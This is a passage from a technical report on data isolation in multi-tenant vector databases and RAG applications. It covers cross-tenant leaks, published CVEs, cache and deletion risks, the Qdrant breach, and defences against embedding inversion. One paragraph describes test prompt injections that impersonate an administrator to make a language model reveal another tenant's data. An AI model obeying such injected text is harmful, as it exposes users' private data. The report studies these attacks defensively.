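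RedMem-Store also removes the risk of forgetting a tenant filter, because each search starts from one user's map. A request with the wrong user's identifier would still return that user's memories. Users' memories are separated only in the directory and the maps. On disk, small collections share 64 KiB pages, so a single page can contain many users' memories.

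## How can one tenant reach another tenant's data through queries?

A tenant can reach another tenant's documents whenever part of the application returns data without checking who requested it. Search is the most obvious example, since it ranks documents by relevance and not by who may read them.

None of this requires embedding inversion, because the application returns readable text or an answer based on it. Keeping the text outside the vector database limits the damage when vectors leak, but it doesn't help here, because the application still fetches the passage and returns it.

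### Relevance without permission

Arceo and Narsing define the results of a safe search as the set

{d ∈ D : relevance(q, d) > θ and P(u, d) = permit}

Here D is the shared collection, q is the query and θ is the minimum relevance. P is the access policy, which permits or denies user u access to document d. Plain vector search checks only relevance, and raising θ cannot replace the access check. In the earlier example with two law firms, the rival's contract scored 1.00 and the firm's own scored 0.96, so raising θ would remove the firm's own contract first.

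To measure the leak, Arceo and Narsing created three artificial tenants (finance, engineering and legal) with 100 documents each and some overlapping topics. They then sent 300 queries in which a user of one tenant looked for another tenant's documents. Without an access check, 98–100% of these queries returned at least one chunk the user had no right to see, compared with none when the check was in place.

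The set-up almost guaranteed the high figure, because the queries asked for forbidden documents, the collection was tiny, and one forbidden chunk counted as a leak. In a separate benchmark with artificial embeddings, 52% of queries leaked when there was no check. Neither figure is an estimate of how often users of a real service would see someone else's data by accident.

The zero depends on the login system mapping every user to the right tenant, nobody changing a document's recorded owner, and the database applying filters correctly. The researchers used a simple stand-in for the login system, so the experiment did not test the first assumption. Besides insiders, they excluded a compromised server and attacks that use timing or caches.

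Another 90 queries contained prompt injections, instructions meant to trick the language model into revealing data, for example by impersonating an administrator. All 90 failed when the check was on, because the forbidden documents never reached the model. Without the check, 62–80% retrieved another tenant's data, but Arceo and Narsing attribute this to ordinary relevance ranking, so an attacker on an unchecked system could get the data with an ordinary query.

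The check worked equally well whether the client program or the server coordinated the search. But a tenant who controls the client can modify it to skip the check, so Arceo and Narsing move the whole process to the server. In their tests, the move added about three seconds per answer. The check itself added about 19 milliseconds, mostly to confirm the user's identity.

### Missing and malformed filters

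Many applications control access in their own code, using a metadata filter that developers have to add to every search. Budigi and Sirigiri simulated bugs in such a filter and found that two of 1,000 queries (0.2%) leaked another tenant's data. No queries leaked data when the filtering happened inside PostgreSQL.

This is weak evidence about real systems because Budigi and Sirigiri built both versions in PostgreSQL and do not describe the simulated bug, so the 0.2% may only reflect how often they made it occur. The result does show why an intermittent fault is hard to notice. If each query had an independent 0.2% chance of leaking, a tester who tried 100 queries would see no leak 82% of the time.

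Better evidence comes from Spring AI, a widely used framework for building AI applications in Java. In 2026, its maintainers disclosed several flaws that could let one user's request reach another user's data. Each has a CVE number, its identifier in a public catalogue of security flaws.

Three of the flaws involved text that users could supply. Applications write their filters in the database's query language. If an application inserts a user's text into a filter without escaping it (marking special characters as ordinary text), the database may treat part of that text as an instruction. The user can then change the condition meant to restrict them.

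Spring's *RediSearch Query via Unescaped TAG Filter Values in RedisVectorStore* (2026) describes this defect in the component that connects Spring AI to the Redis database. An application was at risk if it passed user text into a TAG filter. Spring fixed the defect in versions 1.0.5 and 1.1.4.

A month later, Spring's *VectorStoreChatMemoryAdvisor conversation scoping can lead to cross-tenant memory exfiltration* (2026) reported a similar problem in chat histories kept in a vector store. The framework selected each history by filtering on a conversation identifier. If an application accepted that identifier from the user, an attacker could alter the filter and retrieve other users' conversations, including any passwords in them. Versions 1.0.6 and 1.1.5 fix the problem.

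The mistake came back in version 2.0.0. According to Spring's *RediSearch Tag Injection in RedisChatMemoryRepository Allows Cross-Conversation Data Exposure* (2026), three methods for looking up or deleting chat messages escaped their inputs, but a fourth in the same class did not. An attacker could use that method to match every message in the index.

Escaping works only if every method does it. A safer design never takes the tenant's identifier from the request. In Arceo and Narsing's software, the server builds the filter from the logged-in user's attributes, so the user has no value to tamper with.

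A well-formed filter can also select the wrong data. Spring's *CVE-2026-41712* (2026) describes a default conversation identifier in Spring AI's chat memory that could mix users' data if a developer did not override it. Versions 1.0.7 and 1.1.6 remove the default, so an application that supplies no identifier now stops with an error. This may break working applications after an upgrade, but a developer will notice an error much sooner than another user's messages in a conversation.

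These advisories confirm that the defects existed in released software. They do not show how many applications used the affected components in a vulnerable way, or whether anyone exploited the defects.

### Routes that skip the check

A user may retrieve a record by searching for it, opening it by its identifier, previewing a file or attaching it to a message. Developers often write separate code for each of these, so a filter on search doesn't restrict the others.

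*Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues, 2026) reports an access-control gap in MemClaw, a commercial service that stores shared memories for groups of AI agents. Within each tenant, MemClaw divides agents into "fleets", and an agent needs a certain trust level to read another fleet's memories. When the researchers had an agent below that level request another fleet's memory by identifier, MemClaw returned it.

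The service had correctly identified the agent, but the code that fetched the memory checked only that the memory and the agent belonged to the same tenant. Margalit and colleagues call this a confused deputy, a program that uses its own broad rights for a caller without checking the caller's rights. Arceo and Narsing warn of the same problem when an AI agent uses tools with its own credentials instead of the user's.

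MemClaw's operators fixed the gap the next day by applying the filter that search already used. In a new test, all 36 forbidden requests failed and all 36 requests from agents with sufficient trust succeeded.

The leak was between groups inside one tenant. Margalit and colleagues say that MemClaw enforces the boundary between tenants on every route, but they ran all their experiments in a single tenant, so they did not test that boundary. Several of them work for the company behind MemClaw. The original observation of the leak is based on a few requests and a reading of the code, and nobody can repeat it now that the gap is closed.

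Margalit and colleagues filtered searches to return only memories from the searching agent's fleet, yet 72 of 164 searches (44%) for memories outside the agent's permissions still found them. These searches used a key that was valid for the whole tenant, so an agent with a restricted key might not have got the same results. In a separate experiment, agents outside the writer's fleet found none of the facts they searched for in 80 attempts. The two results are hard to reconcile, and 44% is a poor estimate of how often such filters fail in general.

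A flaw in Dify, an open-source platform for building AI applications, broke the isolation between tenants. Dify's cloud service hosts many organisations, and anyone can open an account. In *DifyTap*, a report from the security company Zafran, Shani and Zaban (2026) describe four flaws they found in the platform.

One flaw was in Dify's preview of documents that users upload for search. Dify checked that the requested file was a document, but not that the user had permission to read it. According to the US National Vulnerability Database (*CVE-2026-41949*), any logged-in user who had a file's identifier could read up to 3,000 characters of it, whichever tenant owned it.

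For a contract, 3,000 characters is roughly the first page, which usually names the parties. The preview showed the exact text, whereas inversion loses most of the wording at that length. Separate collections or namespaces in the vector database would not have prevented the leak, because the preview read the uploaded file, not the index.

The attacker still needed the identifier, a long random string. Shani and Zaban say it might leak through other flaws or a victim's browser history. An unguessable identifier makes an attack harder, but it's a poor substitute for a permission check, because applications don't treat identifiers as secrets and put them in links and logs.

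Another flaw let a user attach someone else's file to a chat message and have the application read it out. Dify checked that the file belonged to the user's tenant, but not that it belonged to the user. OSV's *CVE-2026-41950*, an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, confirms that the full contents of other users' files in the same tenant were exposed. If a company kept salary files and sales brochures in one Dify tenant, the flaw could expose the salary files to employees who should only see the brochures.

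The flaw with the widest reach exposed conversations rather than stored documents. Developers can set Dify to send a copy of every message and response to an outside monitoring service. Dify did not check that the person changing this setting belonged to the tenant that owned the application, so an outsider could receive copies of all future conversations in any publicly accessible application. The remaining flaw gave outsiders limited access to an internal service, mainly to performance data.

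NVD lists version 1.14.2 as the fix for the preview flaw, and OSV lists 1.14.0 as the fix for the attached-files flaw. Shani and Zaban describe 1.14.2 as only a partial fix for the four flaws and 1.15.0 as the complete one. They recommend that users still on 1.14.2 add firewall rules against the flaw in the internal service, which suggests that this was the one still open. Dify's maintainers received the first report in December 2025 and released version 1.14.2 in May 2026. Shani and Zaban do not report any actual theft.

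### Answers reused between users

Running a language model is slow and costs money, so some applications keep a semantic cache, which stores each question's embedding with its answer. When a new question is similar enough to a stored one, the application returns the stored answer without searching the documents or running the model.

Suppose tenant A's lawyer asks, "When does our office lease end?" and the cache stores the answer, "On 3 May 2027." Tenant B's lawyer then asks, "When does our office lease expire?" If the two questions have a cosine similarity of 0.97 and the cache accepts anything above 0.95, B's lawyer receives A's date. Even a perfect filter on the document search wouldn't prevent this, because the application returns the cached answer without running the search.

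Spring AI's semantic cache had this kind of flaw. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-59417* (2026), an entry on a security company's website, reports that the cache separated answers only by a hash (a short fingerprint) of the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions to the model. If an application uses the same instructions for every customer, the hash is also the same, so all customers share one pool of answers.

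An attacker could also use the flaw to plant a misleading answer in the cache for other users to receive later. The flaw has a severity score of 9.1 out of 10. As of 2 December 2026, OffSeq had found no sign that anyone had exploited it.

The fixed versions are 2.0.3, 2.0.2.1, 1.1.10 and 1.0.11. Spring (2026) had released 2.0.3 on 20 November, twelve days before the flaw became public.

The same cache had needed a fix in August. Spring's *Semantic Cache Cross-Tenant Isolation Bypass via SHA-256 Truncation* (2026) reported that the cache's hash could fail to separate different system prompts. The title suggests that truncation was the cause, since a shorter hash has fewer possible values and two different prompts are more likely to share one. Spring fixed this in 2.0.1, but even a hash that never collides cannot separate two customers who have the same system prompt.

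A cached answer is safe to reuse only for someone who could have received it from a fresh search. The cache therefore has to record the tenant and, if permissions differ within the tenant, the user or role. This removes much of the benefit of caching, because most repeated questions come from different people.

Conversation history can cause a similar leak. Arceo and Narsing point out that an application may keep retrieved passages in a long conversation without rechecking permissions at each turn. An employee who moves from HR to sales could still ask about a salary file that the application retrieved last month.

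### Learning that a document exists

Membership inference means testing whether a particular text is in a collection. This can reveal a secret even if the attacker never reads the text. For example, a company planning a takeover does not want a rival to learn that the company's law firm holds a draft merger agreement.

One way to test whether a collection contains a document is to ask questions that only the document could answer. Someone with a leaked copy of a memo could ask about an obscure detail in it, and a correct answer would suggest that the memo is in the collection, even if the application quotes nothing. But the test can mislead if the language model learned the detail in training or guessed it. It works across tenants only if the other tenant's passages reach the model, so a correct tenant filter prevents it. The more likely victim is a department whose colleagues can query a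 shared assistant but aren't allowed to open the files it draws on.

Similarity scores can show more clearly whether the memo is stored. The same encoder normally gives identical texts the same vector, so a stored copy of the memo would score 1.00 against the attacker's copy. An interface that hides a forbidden passage but still shows its score would reveal that the passage exists. A standard contract clause would also score 1.00, but the attacker would learn little about any particular contract from that match.

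If the filter removes other tenants' records completely, the cosine scores of tenant A's own records reveal nothing about B, since each depends only on the query and the record. Keyword search is different. Many systems combine it with vector search, and the common scoring formula BM25 gives rare words a higher weight:

w = ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5))

where N is the number of chunks in the index and n is the number that contain the word. Suppose the index holds a million chunks and only one of A's contains the codename "Halvard". The weight is then 13.41. If one chunk belonging to B also contains it, the weight falls to 12.90, which lowers the score of A's own chunk. A could notice the difference by comparing the score with that of an invented word. This works only if the database counts words across all tenants and the application shows precise scores. The example follows from the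 formula and is not a measured attack on a real service.

Error messages can also reveal whether a record exists to anyone who has its identifier. This happens when an application returns "forbidden" for a record that exists and "not found" for one that does not. After the repair, MemClaw returned "not found" in both cases.

Response times are a weaker signal. In the RedNote experiment, Qdrant read more data per query from the shared collection as other users' memories accumulated, so a tenant might detect from slower responses that the collection had grown. The slowdown would not identify a document, and ordinary variation in server load could hide it.

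A shared semantic cache produces a much larger difference in response time. Arceo and Narsing measured three to seven seconds for a commercial model to write an answer, while a cached answer doesn't need the model. If a question about a possible takeover gets an instant reply, someone else has probably asked something similar. Even if the reply contains only public information, knowing that another client asked could be worth money. Neither Arceo and Narsing nor Margalit and colleagues tested whether one tenant can learn about another from response times.

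## What is exposed if the operator, a disk or a backup is compromised?

An intruder who takes over the operator's systems may be able to read every tenant's records, including any stored text. The barriers between tenants don't prevent this because they restrict only tenants. A stolen disk or backup can expose as much if it is unencrypted, and it may also contain records that tenants think they have deleted.

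### The Qdrant Cloud breach

In late November 2026, intruders got into the control plane of Qdrant's cloud service. They used stolen credentials that Qdrant had created to automate internal operations, according to Qdrant's notice to customers, as summarised in the Russian-language news report *Qdrant взломана. Хакеры захватили административный доступ к облаку* (Antipov, 2026). The credentials gave them administrative rights over part of the control plane, where they obtained further credentials for the systems that run customers' clusters.

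Qdrant detected suspicious activity on 3 December, at least three days after the intruders got in. For 45 minutes that afternoon, a change to database credentials, which Antipov attributes to the intruders, disrupted Qdrant's web console and its interface for managing clusters. Qdrant restored service by resetting the compromised credentials. It also revoked the intruders' access, tightened network restrictions and expanded its logging.

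That evening, Qdrant began maintenance in six regions of Microsoft's Azure cloud, according to outages.live's *Qdrant Cloud* (2026), a copy of the company's status notice. On 6 December it announced "urgent security maintenance" in several of them. According to Qdrant's *Security maintenance* (2026), each cluster in Southeast Asia would be down for about 30 minutes while the company replaced the underlying servers. Qdrant expected up to 60 minutes in Germany and the eastern United States. outages.live's *Qdrant Cloud outage, Dec 6 2026 (ongoing)* (2026) also lists replacements in Britain and Japan. None of these notices mentions the breach, although the timing makes a connection likely. Replacing a server removes anything an intruder installed on it, but doesn't protect data the intruder has already copied.

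As of 6 December, Qdrant had confirmed the administrative access but had not established whether anyone copied data from customers' clusters. The intruders had credentials for the user directory. Qdrant did not log reads of that directory, so it could not rule out that they copied customers' names and email addresses. Qdrant had not said how the intruders stole the first credentials. The number of affected customers and the identity of the intruders were also unknown.

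Qdrant asked customers to replace their clusters' API keys, check their logs for unfamiliar connections and look for unexpected changes in their databases. A new key shuts out anyone who copied the old one. The logs may not show whether an intruder read the data, since someone who controls the underlying server could copy a disk without querying the database.

### Why tenant isolation did not help

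Qdrant isolates clusters from each other to limit what customers can reach, but the operator's systems need broader access because they create, upgrade and back up every customer's clusters. An intruder with the operator's credentials gets the same access.

If a software company keeps 500 law firms' documents in one cluster, an intruder who controls the server can read every firm's documents, whether each firm has its own collection or they all share one that is filtered by metadata.

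If the records contain the contract passages as well as the vectors, the intruder can read the contracts without embedding inversion. If the company keeps the text elsewhere, the intruder gets only the vectors.

Stolen operator credentials should not directly open the databases of customers who use the hybrid version, because Qdrant does not have those databases' API keys or backups. But these customers still download their software from Qdrant, so an intruder who could alter that software might reach them too. The disruption on 3 December interrupted these downloads. Qdrant signs its software and publishes a command for checking the signature. This check would expose an altered version unless the intruder also controlled the signing process. Antipov does not report that anyone altered the software, but Qdrant had not yet said how far the breach affected each version of its service.

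An operator can also expose a database by leaving it reachable from the internet with no password. Anyone who finds the address can then page through the records as an administrator would.

### What encryption stops

Qdrant encrypts all storage volumes in its managed cloud, which protects the data if someone steals a disk. It also protects network traffic from interception with TLS, the standard encryption for internet connections. Premium customers can supply their own keys for the storage volumes.

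| Measure | Stops | Does not stop |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption in transit | Someone intercepting traffic between the application and the database | Someone with access to either end |
| Encryption at rest | Someone who steals or finds a drive without its key | Someone reading data through the running system |
| Customer-held key | Someone trying to open the volume after the customer has withdrawn the key | Someone reading the data while the cluster is running |

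The server has to decrypt the data because ordinary search works on the original numbers. Standard encryption turns a vector into bytes that look random, so a similarity score computed from them would be meaningless. Some systems can search encrypted vectors, but ordinary vector databases hold readable vectors in memory while they work. An intruder with administrative rights on the server may be able to read that memory or export the records with the database's own functions.

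A customer-held key is more useful for limiting how long a breach lasts. After hearing about an intrusion, a customer could shut down the cluster and withdraw the key so that no one could open the volume later. Withdrawing the key would not affect copies that an intruder had made while the cluster was running.

Whether a backup is encrypted depends on how the operator makes it. A copy of an encrypted volume stays encrypted, but a running database decrypts its records before exporting them. The operator then has to encrypt the export again and store the key separately from the backup.

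Qdrant also lets customers limit which network addresses may connect to a cluster, which can make a stolen API key useless from any other address. The limit protects less against an intruder in the control plane, who may be able to change the list of allowed addresses.

### Deleted vectors that stay on disk

Removing a vector from an HNSW graph can cut the paths to its neighbours, and repairing the links takes time. Many databases therefore use soft deletion, which marks a record as deleted but leaves its bytes in storage. The database hides the record from search results, but someone who reads the files directly can still see it.

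Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost Vectors*, tested soft deletion in the databases ChromaDB and Weaviate and in FAISS, a search library from Meta. They took 5,000 Wikipedia articles, cut each to 512 characters, and embedded them with GTR. They stored the embeddings in each system and deleted 500 of them.

ChromaDB returned nothing when the researchers requested a deleted record. They then opened its index file with the HNSW library that ChromaDB uses and recovered all 500 deleted vectors, practically unchanged. The FAISS index they tested has no delete function at all, so an application can only hide records by keeping its own list of them. The researchers read all 5,000 vectors back from that index.

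They could not extract any vectors from Weaviate, because its file format blocked their method. Their only evidence that the vectors were still there after the deletion is that Weaviate's files grew from 52.5 to 55.4 MB. But files would also grow at first in a database that marks vectors as deleted and removes them later. The Weaviate result is therefore a reason to investigate, but much weaker than the direct evidence for ChromaDB and FAISS.

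The researchers describe the risk as indefinite but note that some systems remove deleted vectors later, in batches. They did not measure how long deleted vectors survive in such systems, and they did not test Qdrant or Pinecone. To learn how long the vectors survive, an operator has to find out when the database cleans up its files and whether older backups are kept after that.

Deleted text may also survive. ChromaDB keeps its metadata in SQLite, a database that stores everything in one file. Chakraborttii and colleagues note, while discussing encryption keys, that SQLite's ordinary delete command leaves the old content in the file until something overwrites it. If an application stored its passages there, a thief might recover deleted passages without inverting any vectors, though the researchers did not test this.

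Soft deletion can also slow searches. In a FAISS index of 1,000 vectors, searches still passed through 50 vectors marked as deleted and took 34.8 microseconds on average. Fully removing those 50 vectors reduced the average to 33.3 microseconds. The researchers suggest that an attacker could use the difference to tell whether an operator had really deleted a record. This seems unlikely to work over a network, where ordinary delays vary by far more than 1.5 microseconds.

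### How much the deleted vectors reveal

Chakraborttii and colleagues ran the published Vec2Text model for GTR on deleted vectors from several collections, without further training.

| Texts | ROUGE-L | Details recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 500 Wikipedia articles | 0.207 | Not counted |
| 98 Wikipedia biographies of living people | 0.185 | 25.5% of people's names, 46.4% of places, 6.2% of organisations |
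| 1,000 artificial clinical records made with Faker | 0.085 | 49.9% of surnames, 28.0% of diagnoses, no dates of birth |
| 1,000 artificial patient histories from Synthea | 0.290 | 100% of age and gender "markers" |
| 100 intensive-care notes from MIMIC-III | 0.005–0.009 | Not counted |

The biographies are the best evidence in the table that deleted vectors can identify real people, but the sample is small. If each biography counts once, 25.5% means 25 names out of 98, with a margin of error of about nine percentage points. The test also favoured the attacker, because Morris and colleagues had trained this Vec2Text model on Wikipedia passages, which may have included some of the biographies.

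The low ROUGE-L scores are unsurprising because a 512-character Wikipedia extract is around 100 tokens long, and the model was trained on 32-token passages. Increasing the rounds of correction from one to ten raised ROUGE-L only from 0.204 to 0.207, whereas corrections made a large difference in the original experiments on short passages. An attacker could therefore stop after one round, which took 31 milliseconds per record. At that speed, one GPU could process a million deleted vectors in less than nine hours.

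The scores also need a better baseline than the one in the paper. For comparison, the researchers encrypted the vectors, threw away the key and ran Vec2Text on the result, which gave a ROUGE-L of exactly zero for all 500 Wikipedia texts. Those zeros may only mean that the model couldn't process its input. About one in 256 random 32-bit patterns is not a finite floating-point number, so roughly 95% of encrypted 768-number vectors would contain at least one invalid value.

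In another experiment, they added so much random noise that the vectors had almost no relation to the originals. Vec2Text still wrote fluent text, with a ROUGE-L of about 0.073. That score is a fairer baseline than zero, so the real gain from an intact Wikipedia vector is closer to 0.13 than to 0.21.

Subtracting the same baseline also changes how much of the text appears to survive compression. Many databases save space by storing each vector with fewer bits. The attack scored 0.193 on vectors with 8-bit numbers and 0.123 on vectors with one bit per number. The researchers describe the one-bit score as 59% of the full result, but after subtracting the baseline of 0.073 from both, it is about 37%. The corresponding figure for 8-bit numbers is about 90%, so this common form of compression offers little protection.

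#### Artificial patients and real notes

The researchers filled in clinical records with names and other details made up by a program called Faker, and added abbreviations and other variations to more than half of the records. Such records are more regular than a doctor's notes, which probably makes them easier to reconstruct. The researchers regard the results as close to an upper bound.

Running Vec2Text on 200 random vectors tested whether the surnames could be lucky guesses. A person's name appeared in 42% of the outputs, but none of the surnames belonged to anyone in the dataset. Recovering half of the surnames is therefore good evidence that the vectors contained them.

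The results for gender and age are much weaker evidence. Vec2Text recovered gender for 73.4% of the Faker patients, but a guess would be right half the time because the two values are equally common. For the Synthea patients, whose records are also computer-generated, the researchers report 100% for both gender and age. They don't explain what counts as a marker or how often a guess would succeed. If every history follows the same template, a model might produce some of the right words from the template alone.

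On notes from MIMIC-III, the attack barely worked. The paper attributes this to the Vec2Text model, which had not learned medical language. The length of the notes may also have lowered the score, since ROUGE-L is very low when a short reconstruction is compared with a long original. If the attack perfectly recovered 25 words of a 5,000-word note, the score would be only about 0.01. The paper does not give the length of the notes.

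Further training on about 43,000 medical texts raised the score to 0.077 according to one part of the paper and 0.052 according to another. A search that kept several candidates raised it to 0.232 on what the paper calls the "retained" records. These are probably 20 notes, because one of the models had been trained on 80 of the 100, and the percentages given for the retained records fit a group of 20. The 0.232 suggests that specialised training can help, but it is too uncertain to use as an estimate for hospital data.

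Deleted clinical notes may still be unsafe despite the near failure. Morris and colleagues recovered most of the names in MIMIC-III notes cut to 32 tokens, so a hospital that embeds single sentences faces a much greater risk.

The paper's claim that an attacker need not know the encoder is also unsupported. Its test used three other encoders to compare the original texts with texts already reconstructed from GTR vectors. This shows that the texts are similar under several encoders, not that the attack works on vectors from those encoders. In the paper, applying the GTR model to OpenAI embeddings gave a ROUGE-L of 0.020.

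#### Deleted photographs

Deleted face embeddings were easier to exploit. The researchers deleted one photograph of each of the 158 people in a collection of 4,324 photographs, then compared the deleted vectors with those still in the database. They identified the right person 99% of the time, compared with less than 1% for guessing. The test relied on other photographs of the same people remaining in the database with their names. If all of someone's photographs had been deleted, a thief would need a named picture from elsewhere.

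### Erasure by destroying the key

Overwriting every copy of a deleted record can be slow, especially when old copies are in backups. An operator can instead encrypt the record when it is first stored and later destroy the key. This makes every encrypted copy unreadable at once, including those in backups, as long as nobody has kept the key. With a separate key for each tenant, the operator could erase one tenant's data without affecting the others.

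Chakraborttii and colleagues propose epoch key rotation, which gives each user a key. As they describe it, when a user asks for deletion, the software encrypts the user's vectors, destroys the key and creates a new one for later data. Because the vectors are readable until the deletion request, this protects the live index much as overwriting them with random bytes would. Earlier unencrypted backups remain readable. They acknowledge that anyone who copied the vectors before the rotation can still invert them.

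Their comparison with other methods is therefore uneven. They say that rebuilding the index without the deleted vectors leaves the risk as high as before, because an attacker might have copied the old index first. Key rotation would also fail against such an attacker. A complete rebuild, like key rotation, can work against someone who steals the disk afterwards, provided the database overwrites the old file.

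Rotation is much faster, though. Encrypting 500 vectors took about 2.5 milliseconds, compared with 2.25 seconds for a rebuild, and encrypting 5,000 took about 25 milliseconds. From these measurements, the researchers estimate that 100,000 vectors would take a little over half a second.

Encrypting deleted vectors can make searches less accurate because the vectors stay in the HNSW graph, where their scrambled numbers can misdirect searches. After the researchers encrypted the 500 deleted vectors, recall for the ten nearest results was 90.4%, compared with 100% under soft deletion. They call the loss minimal, but a law firm might disagree if its searches missed about one relevant contract in ten. They recommend regularly removing the encrypted vectors and repairing the links, which brings back some of the work that soft deletion was meant to avoid.

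Destroying a key also takes more than deleting a row from a table. Chakraborttii and colleagues found that ordinary deletion from SQLite left remnants of the keys in the file. Anyone who recovered a key could decrypt the supposedly erased vectors. They recommend overwriting keys before deletion or keeping them in separate security hardware. An intruder with full control of the server could also copy a key from memory while it was in use, and an administrator could keep a copy by backing up the keys.

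After each rotation, the software produces a signed record with the user's identifier, the old and new key periods and the time. An auditor can use it to check that the operator recorded a deletion and that nobody has altered the record since. The record may help an operator document that it met a legal duty to erase data, but the signature cannot prove that every copy of the key is gone.

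## Does altering the vectors protect them?

Altering vectors before storing them can defeat the published inversion models and leave search almost intact. There is much less evidence that it defeats an attacker who knows about the change and adapts to it.

Search and Vec2Text both rely on cosine similarity, so a change to the vectors that preserves search also tends to preserve the information used in the attack. But search only has to rank a lease above a recipe for a query about leases, whereas recovering the text with Vec2Text requires distinguishing 3 May from 5 May, which may change the cosine by only 0.01. A defence can try to remove the small differences between vectors while keeping the large ones.

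Adding noise to the vectors or rounding them can't hide a text's subject from a thief who can search. Neither change involves a secret, so a thief who knows the encoder can embed "ovarian cancer" and look for the closest stolen vectors. This works about as well as the hospital's own search.

### Random noise

The simplest method adds a random amount to every number in the vector:

v′ = v + λz

Here v is the original vector, z is a list of independent random numbers from the standard normal distribution, and λ sets the noise strength. Morris and colleagues tested adding this noise to GTR embeddings of texts cut to 32 tokens, with ten rounds of correction. They measured search quality with NDCG@10, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when relevant documents appear near the top of the first ten results.

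| λ | Search quality (NDCG@10) | Reconstruction (BLEU, 0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.302 | 80.4 |
| 0.001 | 0.302 | 72.3 |
| 0.01 | 0.296 | 10.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.1 |

At λ = 0.01, search quality fell by 2% and reconstruction quality by 87%. At λ = 0.1, search stopped working. *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* repeated the test on five of the search collections and found the same pattern, again with the best balance at 0.01. Chakraborttii and colleagues tested λ = 0.048 on longer texts. ROUGE-L fell from 0.207 to 0.083, close to the 0.073 that Vec2Text gets from meaningless vectors, but searches found only 56% of the true ten nearest neighbours.

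Noise with λ = 0.01 works so well because most of it is at right angles to any particular query, so it barely affects the score. With 768 numbers, the noise has a length of about λ√768, or 0.28, which is more than a quarter of the length of a GTR vector (about 1). But if only the stored vectors carry noise, each dot product with a query of length 1 shifts by a random amount with a standard deviation of only λ. These shifts rarely change which documents come first when λ is 0.01, but they do when λ is 0.1, because some of the thousands of irrelevant passages will gain 0.2 or 0.3 by chance.

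Both studies attacked the noisy vectors with an inverter trained on clean ones. Morris and colleagues point out that an inverter trained on noisy vectors might recover more, and there is room for it to do so. The standard formula for a channel with Gaussian noise limits what a vector of length 1 can carry to

(d / 2) × log₂(1 + 1 / (dλ²)) bits

where d is the number of dimensions. For d = 768 and λ = 0.01 this gives about 1,460 bits, three times the 480 bits in a 32-token text. For λ = 0.1 it gives 68 bits, too few for the text. So the noise that ruins search could rule out exact recovery of most 32-token texts by any attacker, but the noise that search tolerates could not. The formula only shows that there is enough room, not that anyone could build the inverter.

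An attacker can also reduce the noise by averaging if the operator adds fresh noise each time it embeds the same text, for example whenever it rebuilds the index. Averaging 100 noisy vectors of the same text cuts the noise to a tenth, from λ = 0.01 to 0.001, a level at which Vec2Text still reached a BLEU of 72.

### Fewer bits per number

Quantisation stores each number with fewer bits. The simplest 8-bit version finds the largest number in the vector, divides it into 127 steps and rounds every number to the nearest step. If the largest number is 0.127, each step is 0.001, and 0.0634 becomes 0.063.

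The researchers behind *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* rounded GTR embeddings this way and ran the published Vec2Text model on them.

| Collection | NDCG@10, before and after | BLEU, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| ArguAna (arguments) | 0.281 / 0.281 | 59.1 / 19.0 |
| FiQA (financial questions) | 0.207 / 0.206 | 38.5 / 16.0 |
| NFCorpus (medical texts) | 0.246 / 0.245 | 63.1 / 20.7 |
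| Quora (short questions) | 0.844 / 0.844 | 35.9 / 27.3 |
| SciFact (scientific claims) | 0.261 / 0.256 | 56.6 / 24.2 |

A second rounding method, which also shifts the scale to fit the smallest number, gave almost the same results. On these figures, quantisation appears to protect the vectors without a drawback. It needs no tuning, and many databases already offer it.

There are two reasons to doubt the result. First, it conflicts with the finding by Chakraborttii and colleagues that 8-bit vectors kept about 90% of what the attack could recover. Their texts were longer, though, so the attack recovered mostly the gist, which rounding may not affect. Second, the rounding error seems too small to explain such a large drop. A typical number in a 768-number vector of length 1 is about 0.036. Even if the largest were 0.25, the typical rounding error would be about 0.0006, less than the noise at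 λ = 0.001, which lowered Vec2Text's BLEU score by only a tenth. Unless one number dominates the vector, rounding alone shouldn't do so much more damage than that noise.

The paper did not test a retrained inverter here either, but it acknowledges that an attacker could train one on quantised vectors. This is easy because the rounding rule is not secret. The attacker can apply the same rounding to their training vectors, and to each guess before comparing that guess with the target. A quantised vector of 768 numbers at 8 bits each can still hold up to 6,144 bits of information.

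Product quantisation compresses further by splitting a vector into short pieces and replacing each piece with the closest entry in a codebook. In *SHARD*, Kurilenko (2026) compressed vectors from 768 bytes to 48. The restored vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.95 with the originals and kept 67% of their ten nearest neighbours. Chakraborttii and colleagues tested another version of this method and found that inversion kept about two-thirds of its advantage over meaningless vectors.

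### Differential privacy

Noise levels such as 0.01 come from trial and error against one attack. Differential privacy instead gives a limit that holds against every attack, including ones nobody has invented yet. A randomised procedure M satisfies it if, for any two possible inputs x and x′ and any set of outputs O,

Pr[M(x) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ O]

Seeing the output can multiply an observer's odds that the input was x rather than x′ by at most e^ε, so a smaller ε gives stronger protection. This limit is about 2.7 at ε = 1 and about 22,000 at ε = 10.

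Limits tight enough to be useful severely degrade search. Kurilenko tested Gaussian noise calibrated to a slightly looser version of the definition, which allows a failure probability of one in a million. At ε = 1, the noise added to each number had a standard deviation of 8.4, and NDCG@10 was at most 0.011. Search came close to its normal quality in only three of eight tests, all at ε = 32,768. At that setting, the factor e^ε has more than 14,000 digits, so the guarantee is meaningless.

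At ε = 512, search was still nearly useless, with an NDCG@10 between 0.02 and 0.06. Yet someone who had the clean vectors of up to 5,000 candidate texts could match 96–99.5% of the noisy vectors to the right text. Before noise is added, a vector's similarity to its original is 1, well above its similarity to other texts. Relevant and irrelevant search results often differ only slightly in similarity, so it takes much less noise to ruin search than to prevent matching.

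#### SPARSE: noise aimed at chosen concepts

*Concept-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Defending Embedding Inversion Attacks* (Tsai, Hsiao and colleagues, 2026) describes SPARSE, a method meant to get more protection from the same amount of noise. The data's owner lists sensitive words, such as names or diseases, and SPARSE puts most of the noise on the dimensions that reveal them.

To find those dimensions, SPARSE takes sentences that contain the listed words and makes copies without those words. It then learns a mask, which gives each dimension a weight. A classifier has to tell the originals from the copies using only the masked embeddings, while a penalty pushes as many weights as possible towards zero. The dimensions that keep a high weight are the ones that reveal the listed words.

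The noise z then has a probability density proportional to

exp(−ε √(Σᵢ zᵢ² / mᵢ))

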